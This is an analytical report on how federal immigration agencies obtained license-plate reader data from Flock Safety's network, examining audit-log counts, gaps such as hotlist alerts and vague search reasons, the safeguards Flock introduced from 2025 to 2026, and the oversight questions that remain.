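The Organization Audit and the Network Audit record searches, not hotlist alerts. An alert adds no row to either log because no user enters a plate or a reason. A researcher who finds no mention of immigration in a department's audits therefore still can't tell whether its cameras were checking plates against ICE's list. An alert leaves a trace in the audits only if an officer follows it up with a search, for example to see where the car has been over the past month, and the officer may not mention ICE in the reason for that search.

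Flock Safety's safeguards have a similar gap. The immigration filter that the company introduced for California agencies in July 2025 applies to searches. That month, the company also let agencies create their own menus of hotlist reasons, which could be useful when an officer adds a plate by hand but would probably have no effect on plates that come from the FBI.

Alerts can far outnumber searches. Over 30 days in the fall of 2025, Sparks's 45 cameras detected 403,596 vehicles and produced 4,148 hotlist hits, about 138 a day. The department's own officers ran 664 searches in that time, fewer than one for every six hits. The portal reports only the total number of hits, including those for stolen cars, missing children and everything else on the department's lists, so the number from the immigration topic could be zero or several hundred.

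The EFF's request covers only the selected topics, so the agencies' answers show whether the immigration topic was on, but not how many alerts it produced, how often an officer stopped a car or called ICE afterwards, or whether anyone was arrested. In Houston, police check drivers for warrants in NCIC and notify ICE when it has created an entry for the person. The Marshall Project (2025) found that this led ICE to detain a man after a traffic stop. The case is similar, but police found his record through a warrant check rather than a camera alert.

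## How many searches there were

Nobody outside Flock knows how often ICE and CBP have used its network. Published counts range from about a hundred searches to more than 4,000, the figure Koebler reported from Danville's log. Each covers one or a few departments, usually over a few weeks or months, and no two count quite the same thing. Flock stores all its customers' logs, so it could produce a national figure. Two House Democrats asked it for something close to that in August 2025, but no such figure seems to have become public.

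Even a complete set of logs would not include hotlist alerts like those Maass investigated, or show which searches officers ran as a favor to ICE without recording that purpose.

### One search in thousands of logs

Each query appears in the log of every network it covers, so adding several departments' logs together counts the same searches repeatedly. UWCHR found Yakima County's two "ICE" searches in at least ten other agencies' logs, so adding those logs to the county's own could count the two searches as 22. A single Border Patrol query that went to more than 6,000 networks could be counted more than 6,000 times.

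The audits include a search ID and the time of each search, so a researcher with several logs could match the rows and remove duplicates. Most reporters have avoided duplicates by working from a single log. If the department that produced the log had National Lookup on, the log should contain the nationwide searches that other enrolled agencies ran in that period, which makes it a rough sample of searches across the country. It will miss searches that covered only another state or a few chosen networks.

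The number of nationwide searches also differs between logs. The EFF used a public-records request to obtain records of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, or about 1.9 million a month, and shared data from them with Wyden's office. Spokane County's log, which RANGE Media has posted online, has a little over 2 million searches for almost six months. The difference may come from sharing settings, the types of search each file includes or how each agency exported its data. Until someone explains it, estimating a national total from one department's count would be guesswork.

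### The 200 and 175 searches Flock reported

Flock estimated that CBP ran about 200 searches and HSI about 175, while UWCHR found thousands of Border Patrol searches in Washington logs alone. The counts differ partly because those logs came from 17 agencies, and a single nationwide search can appear in each agency's log. If each of 200 nationwide searches appeared in all 17, the logs would contain 3,400 rows.

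UWCHR did not publish a count for each department, but local figures are available from other logs. RANGE Media counted the federal searches in Spokane County's log. Central Current's *Federal immigration agents accessed Syracuse drivers' data through secret Flock Safety deal* gives a figure for Syracuse, New York, and The Daily Herald's *Records* (2025) covers several cities in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. The table also includes the searches from Boulder's log.

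| Source of the count | Period in 2025 | HSI searches | CBP searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's estimate | Both trials | About 175 | About 200 |
| Spokane County log | January 1 to June 23 | 182 | 186 |
| Syracuse police data | March 10 to May 1 | 175 | Trial not yet started |
| Snohomish County logs | March to June | At least 175 | At least 200 |
| Boulder log | May 13 to June 13 | Trial already over | At least 118 |

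Local counts support Flock's figure for HSI. The counts from Spokane and Syracuse, on opposite sides of the country, are almost identical to each other and to Flock's, as expected if HSI sent nearly every query to the whole national pool. Central Current calls the Syracuse searches "CBP-related", but they stop on May 1, the day HSI's trial ended and eight days before CBP's began. The Daily Herald attributes the 175 searches it reports to DHS as a whole, but their dates also fit HSI. The three counts total 532, but they probably record the same 180 or so searches.

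The CBP figure is harder to accept. The highest published count of Border Patrol searches in a single department's log seems to be Spokane County's 186. The Daily Herald's "at least 200" covers Lake Stevens, Marysville and Mukilteo together, and the paper did not explain whether it counted a search covering more than one city once or once for each city. The paper also reported more than 1,000 searches of Mukilteo's data, but that count includes all federal agencies, not just Border Patrol.

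But Spokane County's log stops on June 23, two months before CBP's trial ended, and UWCHR found that Border Patrol's searches peaked in July and August. If Flock's estimate of 200 searches is right, CBP ran only about 14 in its two busiest months. Border Patrol averaged about four searches a day in the log, and at that pace the trial would have produced around 440. The true number was probably higher because searches peaked after the log ended, so Flock's estimate is very likely too low for the whole trial.

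Several things could explain the shortfall, though nobody has documented any of them:

- Flock may have counted only the first part of the trial. At Spokane County's pace, CBP would have reached 200 searches in the last days of June.
- It may have counted nationwide lookups and left out ordinary searches, which make up most of the Border Patrol rows in Woodburn's log.
- It may have treated repeated queries about one vehicle as a single search.
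- It may simply have made a mistake, as it had when it told customers it had no relationship with DHS.

Langley wrote in August that Flock had reviewed the audit logs, so the company was in a good position to clear this up. In its reply to the Washington study, *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock complained of factual errors and said it would have provided data if the researchers had asked, but the reply contains no search counts.

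Even a correct total for CBP and HSI would omit other federal agencies that may help with deportations. In the Snohomish County logs, the Postal Inspection Service made at least 1,905 searches between April and June, far more than the two DHS agencies. The Daily Herald cited a Washington Post report that the service had joined a DHS task force focused on finding and deporting undocumented immigrants. The service also investigates mail theft and drug shipments, and the published totals don't separate those searches from any made for immigration enforcement.

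### Counting by keyword

To count the searches that local officers run for ICE, researchers have to rely on the reason field. They search one department's Network Audit for words that suggest immigration enforcement, such as "ICE", "immigration" and "ERO", and count the rows that contain them. They then have to read those rows, because a simple text search for "ice" also finds "police", and one for "ero" also finds "heroin".

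Sundberg (2025), in *License Plate Readers Proliferate in Washington, Bringing Concerns over ICE Overreach*, examined the search log of the King County Housing Authority, a public housing agency in the Seattle area with 13 plate readers at five of its properties. Between February 1 and June 6, 2025, outside police searched its cameras hundreds of times with "ICE" as the reason. They entered "ICE pick up" for another 42 searches, "ICE op" or "ICE operation" for 27, and "ICE Fugitive" or "ICE FUGOPS" for 21. For another 128, they used "immigration", alone or in a phrase such as "immigration warrant".

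At least 1,279 other searches mentioned "HSI" or "Homeland Security". Sundberg reported them separately because HSI also investigates ordinary crime. Including them could easily have doubled her total. Leaving out HSI cases would cut The Barbed Wire's 2024 count for Texas from 91 to about 30. Neither way of counting is wrong, but articles based on the same log can report very different numbers depending on whether they include HSI.

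Abbreviations cause smaller errors. Sundberg interpreted "CIC" in the housing authority's log as the Army's Counterintelligence Corps. A Border Patrol user entered the same abbreviation in one of the searches that Woodburn released, where it probably meant something else.

The keyword count also misses searches. For most of the period these logs cover, the reason field accepted any text, and the EFF found that officers usually entered only a few words or even one. The count would find nearly every search made to help federal immigration officers if police always gave a reason such as "ICE" or "immigration", as they must according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*.

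Lynnwood, a city in Snohomish County, had nationwide lookup on for 11 days in the summer of 2025. The Daily Herald reported that agencies outside Washington ran more than 100,000 searches of the city's network in that time. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, ran nearly 800 of them. It gave "immigration" as the reason for seven searches and "investigation", with no case number, for 99. Some of those 99 may also have been for immigration, but a keyword count would include only the seven.

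In Spokane County's log, RANGE Media found almost 70,000 searches with "investigation" as the only reason and no case number. Variations such as "inv" and "investigative" brought the number of vague searches into the hundreds of thousands. The county's training slides from 2024 listed "investigation" as a bad reason to enter, yet county deputies and Spokane city police had used such reasons at least 81 times. They ran another 20 searches with "1" as the reason.

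### The school-district cameras

The keyword method produced a particularly detailed count in Texas, where schools own some of the cameras. *ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026), co-published by the education news site The 74 and The Guardian, analyzed audit logs from six Texas school districts. The NOTICE Coalition, a network of researchers and activists who oppose surveillance of young people, had obtained many of the records. More than 100 public school systems nationwide have installed Flock cameras.

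The main figures come from the Alvin Independent School District, south of Houston, which has 30,000 students and eight Flock cameras. Over about a month, from December 2025 to early January 2026, more than 3,100 police agencies ran over 733,000 searches that included those cameras. Thirty of those agencies gave immigration-related reasons for a total of 620 searches. Searches for civil immigration matters were more than twice as common as those for criminal ones.

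By then Flock required users to choose from a list of standard reasons, so The 74 had clearer labels than earlier researchers did. Its reporters also asked the police agencies about their searches, and some confirmed that they had run them for immigration enforcement. A lieutenant in Carrollton, Georgia, said federal agents had asked one of his officers to run searches and that his department would help with such requests "no questions asked". In Galveston County, Texas, a constable whose deputies have 287(g) powers said their searches had led to several arrests. Such evidence of results is unusual, but he did not say whether a school camera had helped find anyone.

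Other agencies disputed the labels. In Little Elm, Texas, a detective had chosen "immigration" while helping DHS with a sex crimes investigation and a terrorism-related case, and a police captain said the department would correct the practice. Police in Texas City blamed a "clerical error". Mesquite police said they had been looking for a man wanted on felony charges whom they believed to be in the country unlawfully. The reason listed for those searches was "Immigration (criminal)", which is accurate in a way but easy to misread as a search on behalf of ICE.

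The largest uncertainty concerns 238 of the 620 searches, which came from one deputy in Grant County, Indiana, and all gave the reason "Immigration (civil/administrative) – Test". The sheriff's chief deputy said they were part of a confidential investigation and would not elaborate. The word "Test" suggests that someone may have been trying out the software, in which case more than a third of Alvin's immigration searches were not attempts to find anyone. Without them, the total is 382.

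Florida's wildlife officers ran more than 60 of the immigration searches in Alvin's log and 38 in the Ball State University log that 404 Media reported on. The two logs overlap for part of January, so adding the figures would probably count some searches twice.

A nationwide search covers every camera in the pool, so a search can appear in Alvin's log even if the officer did not intend to search a school's cameras. Police in Mesquite said they had no efficient way to leave schools out. The 74 found no evidence that school districts used the cameras for immigration enforcement. Alvin's settings seem to have prevented its own officers from doing so, but they did not stop officers in other states.

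According to records, the campus police chief's administrative assistant at the Huffman Independent School District, northeast of Houston, approved Border Patrol's request for access in May 2025, the month CBP's trial began. The district said it was reviewing the matter. Maass told The 74 that agencies often approve such requests without question, and compared them to grandparents who accept every friend request on Facebook.

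### What the vague searches could hide

Immigration searches made up 620 of the 733,000 searches in Alvin's log, or about one in 1,180. Without the Grant County searches, the share falls to about one in 1,900.

The share is similarly small elsewhere. It was 0.082 percent of the out-of-state queries in Ventura County's audit and about 0.05 percent in Spokane County's log, which has more than 1,000 immigration searches among about 2 million. The Texas Tribune examined about 615,000 searches of the Texas Department of Public Safety's network from a single month and found 111 whose reasons mentioned HSI, CBP or immigration, or 0.018 percent even with HSI included. More than 58,000 of the searches were for traffic infractions such as running a stop sign.

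These percentages count only the searches that someone labeled. The EFF's set of 11.4 million gives an idea of how many searches nobody can classify: in more than 14 percent of them, according to Wyden, the reason was just the word "investigation", with no case number. Applying that rate to Alvin's log gives a rough sense of scale:

1. Fourteen percent of 733,000 is about 103,000 searches with no readable purpose.
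2. Alvin's log has 620 searches labeled as immigration-related.
3. The unreadable searches would therefore outnumber the labeled ones by about 165 to one.

If Alvin's log resembled the EFF's data, 103,000 is an upper limit on how many searches for ICE could have been logged under one vague word. It is not an estimate of how many such searches police ran. Most of the 103,000 would probably be ordinary police work, such as looking for a stolen car or a burglary suspect. But if only one in 165 was for immigration enforcement, the true number of immigration searches would be twice the number labeled that way.

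The borrowed rate may also be wrong for Alvin. Wyden described the EFF's data in October 2025, two months before Flock began requiring standard offense types, so officers may have had less chance to enter "investigation" alone by the time of Alvin's log. In Spokane County's log, only about 3.5 percent of searches have that exact word and no case number. That rate would give roughly 26,000 unreadable searches at Alvin, or about 41 for every labeled one. But the Spokane share rises to a tenth or more with variations of "investigation" included.

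A menu of standard reasons reduces vague entries but can't prevent false ones. An officer who wants to hide an immigration search can choose "stolen vehicle", and the upper limit of 103,000 excludes such searches. Nobody has measured how common they are. An officer in Washington or Illinois who enters the real reason could be admitting to a violation of state law, while officers in Texas or Florida have little reason to hide a search that their state permits. A keyword count is therefore most likely to miss the searches that are most likely to be illegal.

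### Whether misuse is rare

Langley argues that misuse of Flock's system is very rare compared with its benefits. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Admits Police Abuse Is a Problem, Then Defends His Company*, an article based on a podcast interview, he said any abuse was unacceptable and the company needed to get it down to zero. But according to Tech Brew, he also said that police had solved over a million cases with the technology in the previous year, and that the level of abuse was "incredibly low relative to that".

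The labeled searches give this argument some support. Immigration searches make up less than 0.1 percent of every log for which a share is available, and some of them turned out to concern other crimes. Many of the rest were legal where the officer worked. Langley is very probably right if he means that proven misconduct is a tiny part of police use of Flock.

His comparison of known abuses with solved cases is flawed, because the number of known abuses depends on how hard anyone has looked for them, and a large number of solved cases doesn't show that anyone has looked. Wyden considers the searches that journalists and activists have found "likely just the tip of the iceberg", because he presumes that most officers who use Flock to find immigrants won't enter that as the reason. Wyden has no count of the hidden searches either. A better measure would be the share of searches found to be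 improper when a random sample is checked against police case files.

Langley's comparison also leaves out immigration searches that are lawful where the officer works but use cameras in cities whose own police are not allowed to run such searches. Eliminating misuse would not necessarily reduce the number of these searches.

Flock Safety makes a stronger case in *What Happens if Law Enforcement Misuses the Flock System?* The company concedes that no system can eliminate misconduct, but argues that what matters is whether people can find it afterwards. It says its permanent logs make every search reviewable.

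One case on the Institute for Justice's (2026) list of plate-reader abuses supports part of this claim. In September 2026, authorities arrested a deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, who allegedly used Flock 300 times to search for a woman he wanted to date. The log made it possible to catch him, but it was reporters from the news outlet TCPalm who noticed the unusual pattern in the department's audit data.

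Immigration searches are harder to find in this way. A reader can spot three hundred searches for the same woman, but if an ICE agent phones in a plate and an officer searches for it once, giving "investigation" as the reason, that search looks like thousands of others. The EFF similarly objects that audit logs record what a user enters but not whether the search was legitimate. An officer can reuse a genuine case number for an unauthorized search.

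Few agencies seem to review outside searches closely. None of the police officials The 74 contacted said they used the logs to check whether outsiders had a legitimate reason to search their data. Maass thought the volume in Alvin's log made such a review practically impossible. A person reading one row per second would need about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read that single month's log. Software could narrow the list by keyword, but it would miss vague and false reasons, just as researchers do.

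Flock could examine searches across all of its customers, which no single department can. Wyden wrote in October 2025 that the company did not proactively audit those searches, and quoted its communications chief telling the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police."

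## What Flock changed and which routes stayed open

Flock's changes since the summer of 2025 have probably ended direct searches by ICE and CBP, but they have had much less effect on searches that local officers run on ICE's behalf. The table lists the main changes, with dates from Flock Safety, and the route each one addresses.

| Change | When | Route it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No more federal pilots | August 2025 | Accounts Flock gave to federal agencies |
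| Federal agencies become a separate type of organization, without statewide or national lookup | August 2025 | Federal searches through lookup |
| Federal agencies can no longer find or request partners in two states | July 2025 (Virginia), August 2025 (California) | One-to-one sharing |
| One switch turns off all federal sharing | January 2026 | One-to-one sharing |
| Filters block immigration searches | June to August 2025 in seven states; optional elsewhere since November 2025 | Local searches for ICE |
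| Every search needs a standard offense type | December 2025 | Local searches for ICE |
| Users see a notice about state immigration and reproductive care laws after login | February 2026 | Local searches for ICE |

### Federal accounts

Ending the pilots closed the most direct route, and later events suggest it has stayed closed. The ICE agent in Savannah who used his wife's police login in 2026 would have had little reason to do so if DHS had given him a login of his own. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that federal officers needed willing contacts in state or local police to get data from Flock.

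Flock no longer runs trials for federal agencies, but it still sells to them. In September 2025, a month after CBP's trial ended, the National Park Service ordered a Flock system for the US Park Police in the Washington, D.C., area. Federal customers can still set up one-to-one sharing with any police department that agrees, where the law allows it. ICE can therefore still get data indirectly, because one federal agency can run searches on behalf of another, as the ATF agent in Loveland did.

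Removing federal agencies from statewide and national lookup was probably the most effective change. A federal query that once covered thousands of networks should now cover only departments that have accepted a one-to-one request. The public evidence for this comes mainly from Flock, because most of the Washington logs that exposed the problem end around the time CBP's trial ended, or earlier.

Flock has also made it harder for a department to accept a federal agency's request by accident. In January 2026, Flock said it clearly labeled federal requests so that local officials could see who was asking. A label might not have stopped the assistant at the Texas school district who approved Border Patrol's request in May 2025. The default Flock described by late March is a stronger safeguard, because federal sharing is now off unless a department turns it on. Flock doesn't say whether the new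 default ended links that departments had already accepted, so some may still be active.

These controls work only if the settings do what Flock says they do. Speaking for Flock in an NPR story that November, Holly Beilin said the company had never opted an agency into sharing the agency hadn't chosen. NPR soon clarified that a Flock representative had told San Diego officials in June that the company had mistakenly made their police department's data available to other California departments (NHPR, *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data*, 2025). No federal agency was involved, but the same kind of mistake could give federal agencies access that a department had chosen to deny them. Flock's new log of setting changes should at least make such disputes easier to settle.

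### Searches by local officers

The immigration filters apply automatically in California, Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. A similar filter for reproductive care covers 14 states and Washington, D.C. When an officer gives a prohibited reason, the software leaves the protected cameras out of the search but still lets the officer search others. If a Florida deputy enters "immigration" as the reason, the search should skip cameras in Illinois but can still return sightings from a Georgia department's cameras, unless that department has turned on the filter.

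The filters also make the logs harder to interpret. Flock Safety said in January 2026 that blocked queries are not "processed, stored, or logged" on the cameras the filter protects. If that means they leave no row in the department's Network Audit, outsiders can't count the searches the filters have stopped. If a Washington log from 2026 contains no immigration searches, officers elsewhere may have stopped trying them, or their attempts may just no longer appear in it.

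Any such filter depends on officers entering the real reason. According to Wilkins, Chad Marlow of the ACLU told The Atlantic in November 2026 that some users had entered "investigation" or a joke as their reason, and that the system had "no actual speed bumps". Wilkins doesn't date Marlow's examples, so some may predate December 2025, when Flock began to require a standard offense type.

The offense type makes searches easier to classify, but it doesn't prevent them. Police on Florida's Treasure Coast ran 216 immigration searches in the first three months of 2026, up from none in early 2025, according to Ban the Cams' *Florida police ramp up use of Flock license plate readers for ICE* (2026). These agencies had previously said they played no active role in immigration enforcement. The practice may have grown less than the figures suggest, because officers who would have typed "investigation"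 a year earlier may now be choosing a more accurate immigration category from the new menu. But these searches took place after Flock had introduced most of its safeguards, as did those by Florida's wildlife officers in January.

A Florida state trooper who spoke anonymously to the Washington Examiner described how such a request works. ICE agents call about a person they want to arrest. If they can show a criminal or deportation warrant, the trooper uses Flock to check where and when the person's car usually travels, which helps the agents plan the arrest. The trooper said officers have to enter a case number and a reason. These requirements don't prevent a search that the officer considers lawful and is willing to record.

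Flock introduced stricter controls in Virginia in July 2025, after a new state law. It revoked all out-of-state sharing, stopped federal agencies from requesting access and required a case number for every search. Limits on who may search are more reliable than a filter because they don't depend on an officer's honesty about the reason. But they can't control what an approved officer does with the results, as the Richmond sergeant's case showed.

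### Logins, audits and alerts

Flock's list of safeguards does not include a requirement for multi-factor authentication. In their request for a federal investigation, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited reports that hackers had stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Wyden's office added in *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company* that hackers could get around the types of multi-factor authentication Flock supported. The company did not itself support the phishing-resistant type that federal agencies must use.

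A better second check would make stolen passwords less useful. It would do less to stop officers from sharing their access willingly, since the officer in Savannah could have given her husband the code as well as the password. It also wouldn't stop task force officers who search under their own names. *Atlanta surveillance is more vast than you think* (2026), an Atlanta Journal-Constitution opinion piece citing a local news outlet, says two people with Atlanta police logins ran 15 searches over five days in March 2025 to track migrants. One was a police investigator on an FBI task force.

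Flock also offers departments a tool called Audit Assistance, and cites arrests of officers who misused the system as proof that its auditing works. The ACLU of South Dakota objects in *Despite new updates, Flock's creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat* that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. The group wants an independent evaluation. The arrests it discusses involved searches for personal reasons, such as stalking, so they are even weaker evidence of how well the tool would detect a search for ICE.

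None of the changes on Flock's list turns off alerts from ICE's hotlist, which the EFF found some departments using.

Plate data can also reach federal agencies through other databases. Koebler (2026) reported in *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* that the federal government had built a massive database of plate records through an anti-drug-trafficking program. If a city's Flock records are copied into such a database, the city can't use its Flock settings to control who searches the copies.

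### How Flock's statement on ICE changed

Flock's web page on ICE had at least three versions in 2026. The earliest shows both January 6 and January 27 as dates. In it, Flock denied working with ICE "or any other sub-agency of the Department of Homeland Security" and denied having a contract with any of them.

A saved copy of the second version also shows the date January 6, but it links to company posts from as late as March 20. In this version, Flock Safety kept both denials and mainly made the exception for agencies that deliberately allow ICE access more prominent by putting it in the opening paragraph. The January text made a similar point much further down, where it said a local customer must explicitly grant any federal access.

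The third version, dated October 1, 2026, was still on Flock's site in mid-November. In it, Flock Safety denies working with ICE or having a contract with it, but no longer mentions the rest of DHS in either denial. The company dropped the broader wording between late March and October 1 and gives no reason on the page. It may have done so because a general denial about DHS looked odd above a list that included CBP's trial. The change could also leave room for sales to other DHS agencies, but it doesn't show that Flock had made any, and a company spokesperson denied in November that it had a DHS contract.

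By late March, Flock had also removed a sentence saying that all sharing relationships were "explicitly configured and visible to the customer". That month, Flock admitted that out-of-state agencies had been able to access some California networks by mistake. The company may have realized that the sentence was no longer defensible, or it may only have been shortening the page.

### Whether ICE has a contract

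*Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief from June 2026, stated that ICE had "recently contracted with Flock Safety". It cited a 404 Media article and an EFF post for this claim, but no contract or award record. Koebler had reported for 404 Media in May 2025 that ICE had no formal contract with Flock.

Federal award data supports Flock's denial. Sweetspot's *FLOCK GROUP INC*, a summary of those records from about May 2026, lists three awards to the company, worth $297,050 in total:

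- The National Park Service accounts for $231,600, in a single award.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for the other $65,450, in two awards.

Neither agency is part of DHS. The summary would miss an award made later in the year, and a purchase through a reseller could appear under the reseller's name. But the Washington Examiner reported in August that neither ICE nor CBP had a contract with Flock, and in October even members of Congress who objected to ICE's access said there was no formal contract behind it. The Michigan brief is therefore very probably wrong.

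Conflicting accounts of Flock's federal pilot projects may have led readers to believe that ICE signed a contract. Marlow and Stanley (2026) wrote in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* that Flock had "contracts" with CBP and DHS for the pilots, while Flock describes a pilot as something that comes before a contract. The distinction matters for procurement records, but HSI searched drivers' plates in March 2025 whether or not the pilot counted as a contract.

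In November, Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki went further, calling the company the only major plate-reader provider without a DHS contract. Stanley (2025) offers some support in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, noting that the ACLU of Northern California had described ICE's use of a rival Motorola system in 2019. But one competitor's past work for ICE doesn't show that every other major provider has a DHS contract now.

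### Who controls shared data

Flock's main defense is that each customer owns its data and decides who may see it. The company says it can't overrule a city's decision about whether to work with ICE. Langley makes the same point about ownership in The Week's *Tools of surveillance*. He also argues that communities trust their police with guns and tasers and should trust them with a camera that reads plates. The democratic argument for Flock's position is reasonable, because elected officials and police chiefs answer to local voters, while a software company in Atlanta doesn't. If Florida wants its officers to help ICE, it is not obvious that Flock should stop them.

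Marlow and Stanley object that Flock's response misses the issue, which "was never about having direct access", because Flock knew that ICE could get data indirectly through state and local police. A city that owns its data can control which agencies may search its cameras, but it can't approve each search or stop an approved officer from giving ICE the result. When Yakima County's "ICE" searches covered Washington agencies' cameras, those agencies all owned their data but had no say in the searches.

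A city can avoid this by sharing with nobody, as Charlottesville did, but it then loses access to other cities' cameras. Most departments would lose a lot by doing so, though Flock could reasonably say that they still have a choice. They wouldn't have to refuse all sharing if they could share data for some purposes and not others. Flock's filters are an attempt to offer that, so the company accepts that an owner has an interest in how others use its data. But the filters rely on the searching officer's description of the purpose.

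Owners have also lost some of their ability to check outside searches afterwards. Flock says it masks fields in the Network Audit to protect officers and active investigations. A city that suspects an outside search was improper must now ask Flock or the agency that ran the search for details that the city could previously read in its own log.

Flock also has more power over sharing than its statement suggests. To comply with state law, it ended all out-of-state sharing in Virginia and turned off National Lookup across California, regardless of what individual departments had chosen. Flock is technically able to restrict its customers' choices in the same way where the law allows help for ICE, so whether to do so is a policy decision.

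Contracts can also weaken a customer's control. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's opinion piece describes a provision in Atlanta's contract that lets Flock share data with law enforcement, including federal agencies, for "investigative purposes", regardless of the settings police choose in the software. Flock says it never shares data on its own. Both can be true if Flock has never used the provision, and the piece gives no example of Flock using it.

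### The October letter to ICE

By late 2026, some members of Congress were questioning ICE instead of Flock. Representatives Brittany Pettersen of Colorado and Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, both Democrats, led a letter to ICE's acting director, David Venturella, with support from about three dozen members of Congress. According to Wilkins, the letter called the practice "the quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system" beyond meaningful public oversight.

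Pettersen's October 23 press release, carried by Targeted News Service, cited a "recent investigation" that found more than 4,000 searches. That figure probably comes from the Danville log, which 404 Media published 17 months earlier. If so, the lawmakers relied on a count that predates nearly all of Flock's safeguards.

ICE is still a sensible agency to ask, because its emails and case files may show how often its agents ask local police to run searches. Flock's logs don't record those requests. On October 27, DeFlock The USA's *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026) noted that nobody yet knew how ICE would respond. No answer seems to have become public by the end of November.

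The requests continued in the meantime. According to Marlow, ICE agents had obtained thousands of lookups this way. A former senior ICE official told the Washington Examiner that the practice began before Trump returned to office in 2025 and had grown since, as more departments bought Flock cameras and signed agreements to help ICE. Neither Marlow nor the official gave figures showing how fast it had grown.

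Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to get a warrant before accessing this kind of data, according to The Week. Such a law could restrict requests made by phone or email, which Flock's settings can't block, if it also covered data that a local officer looks up and passes on.
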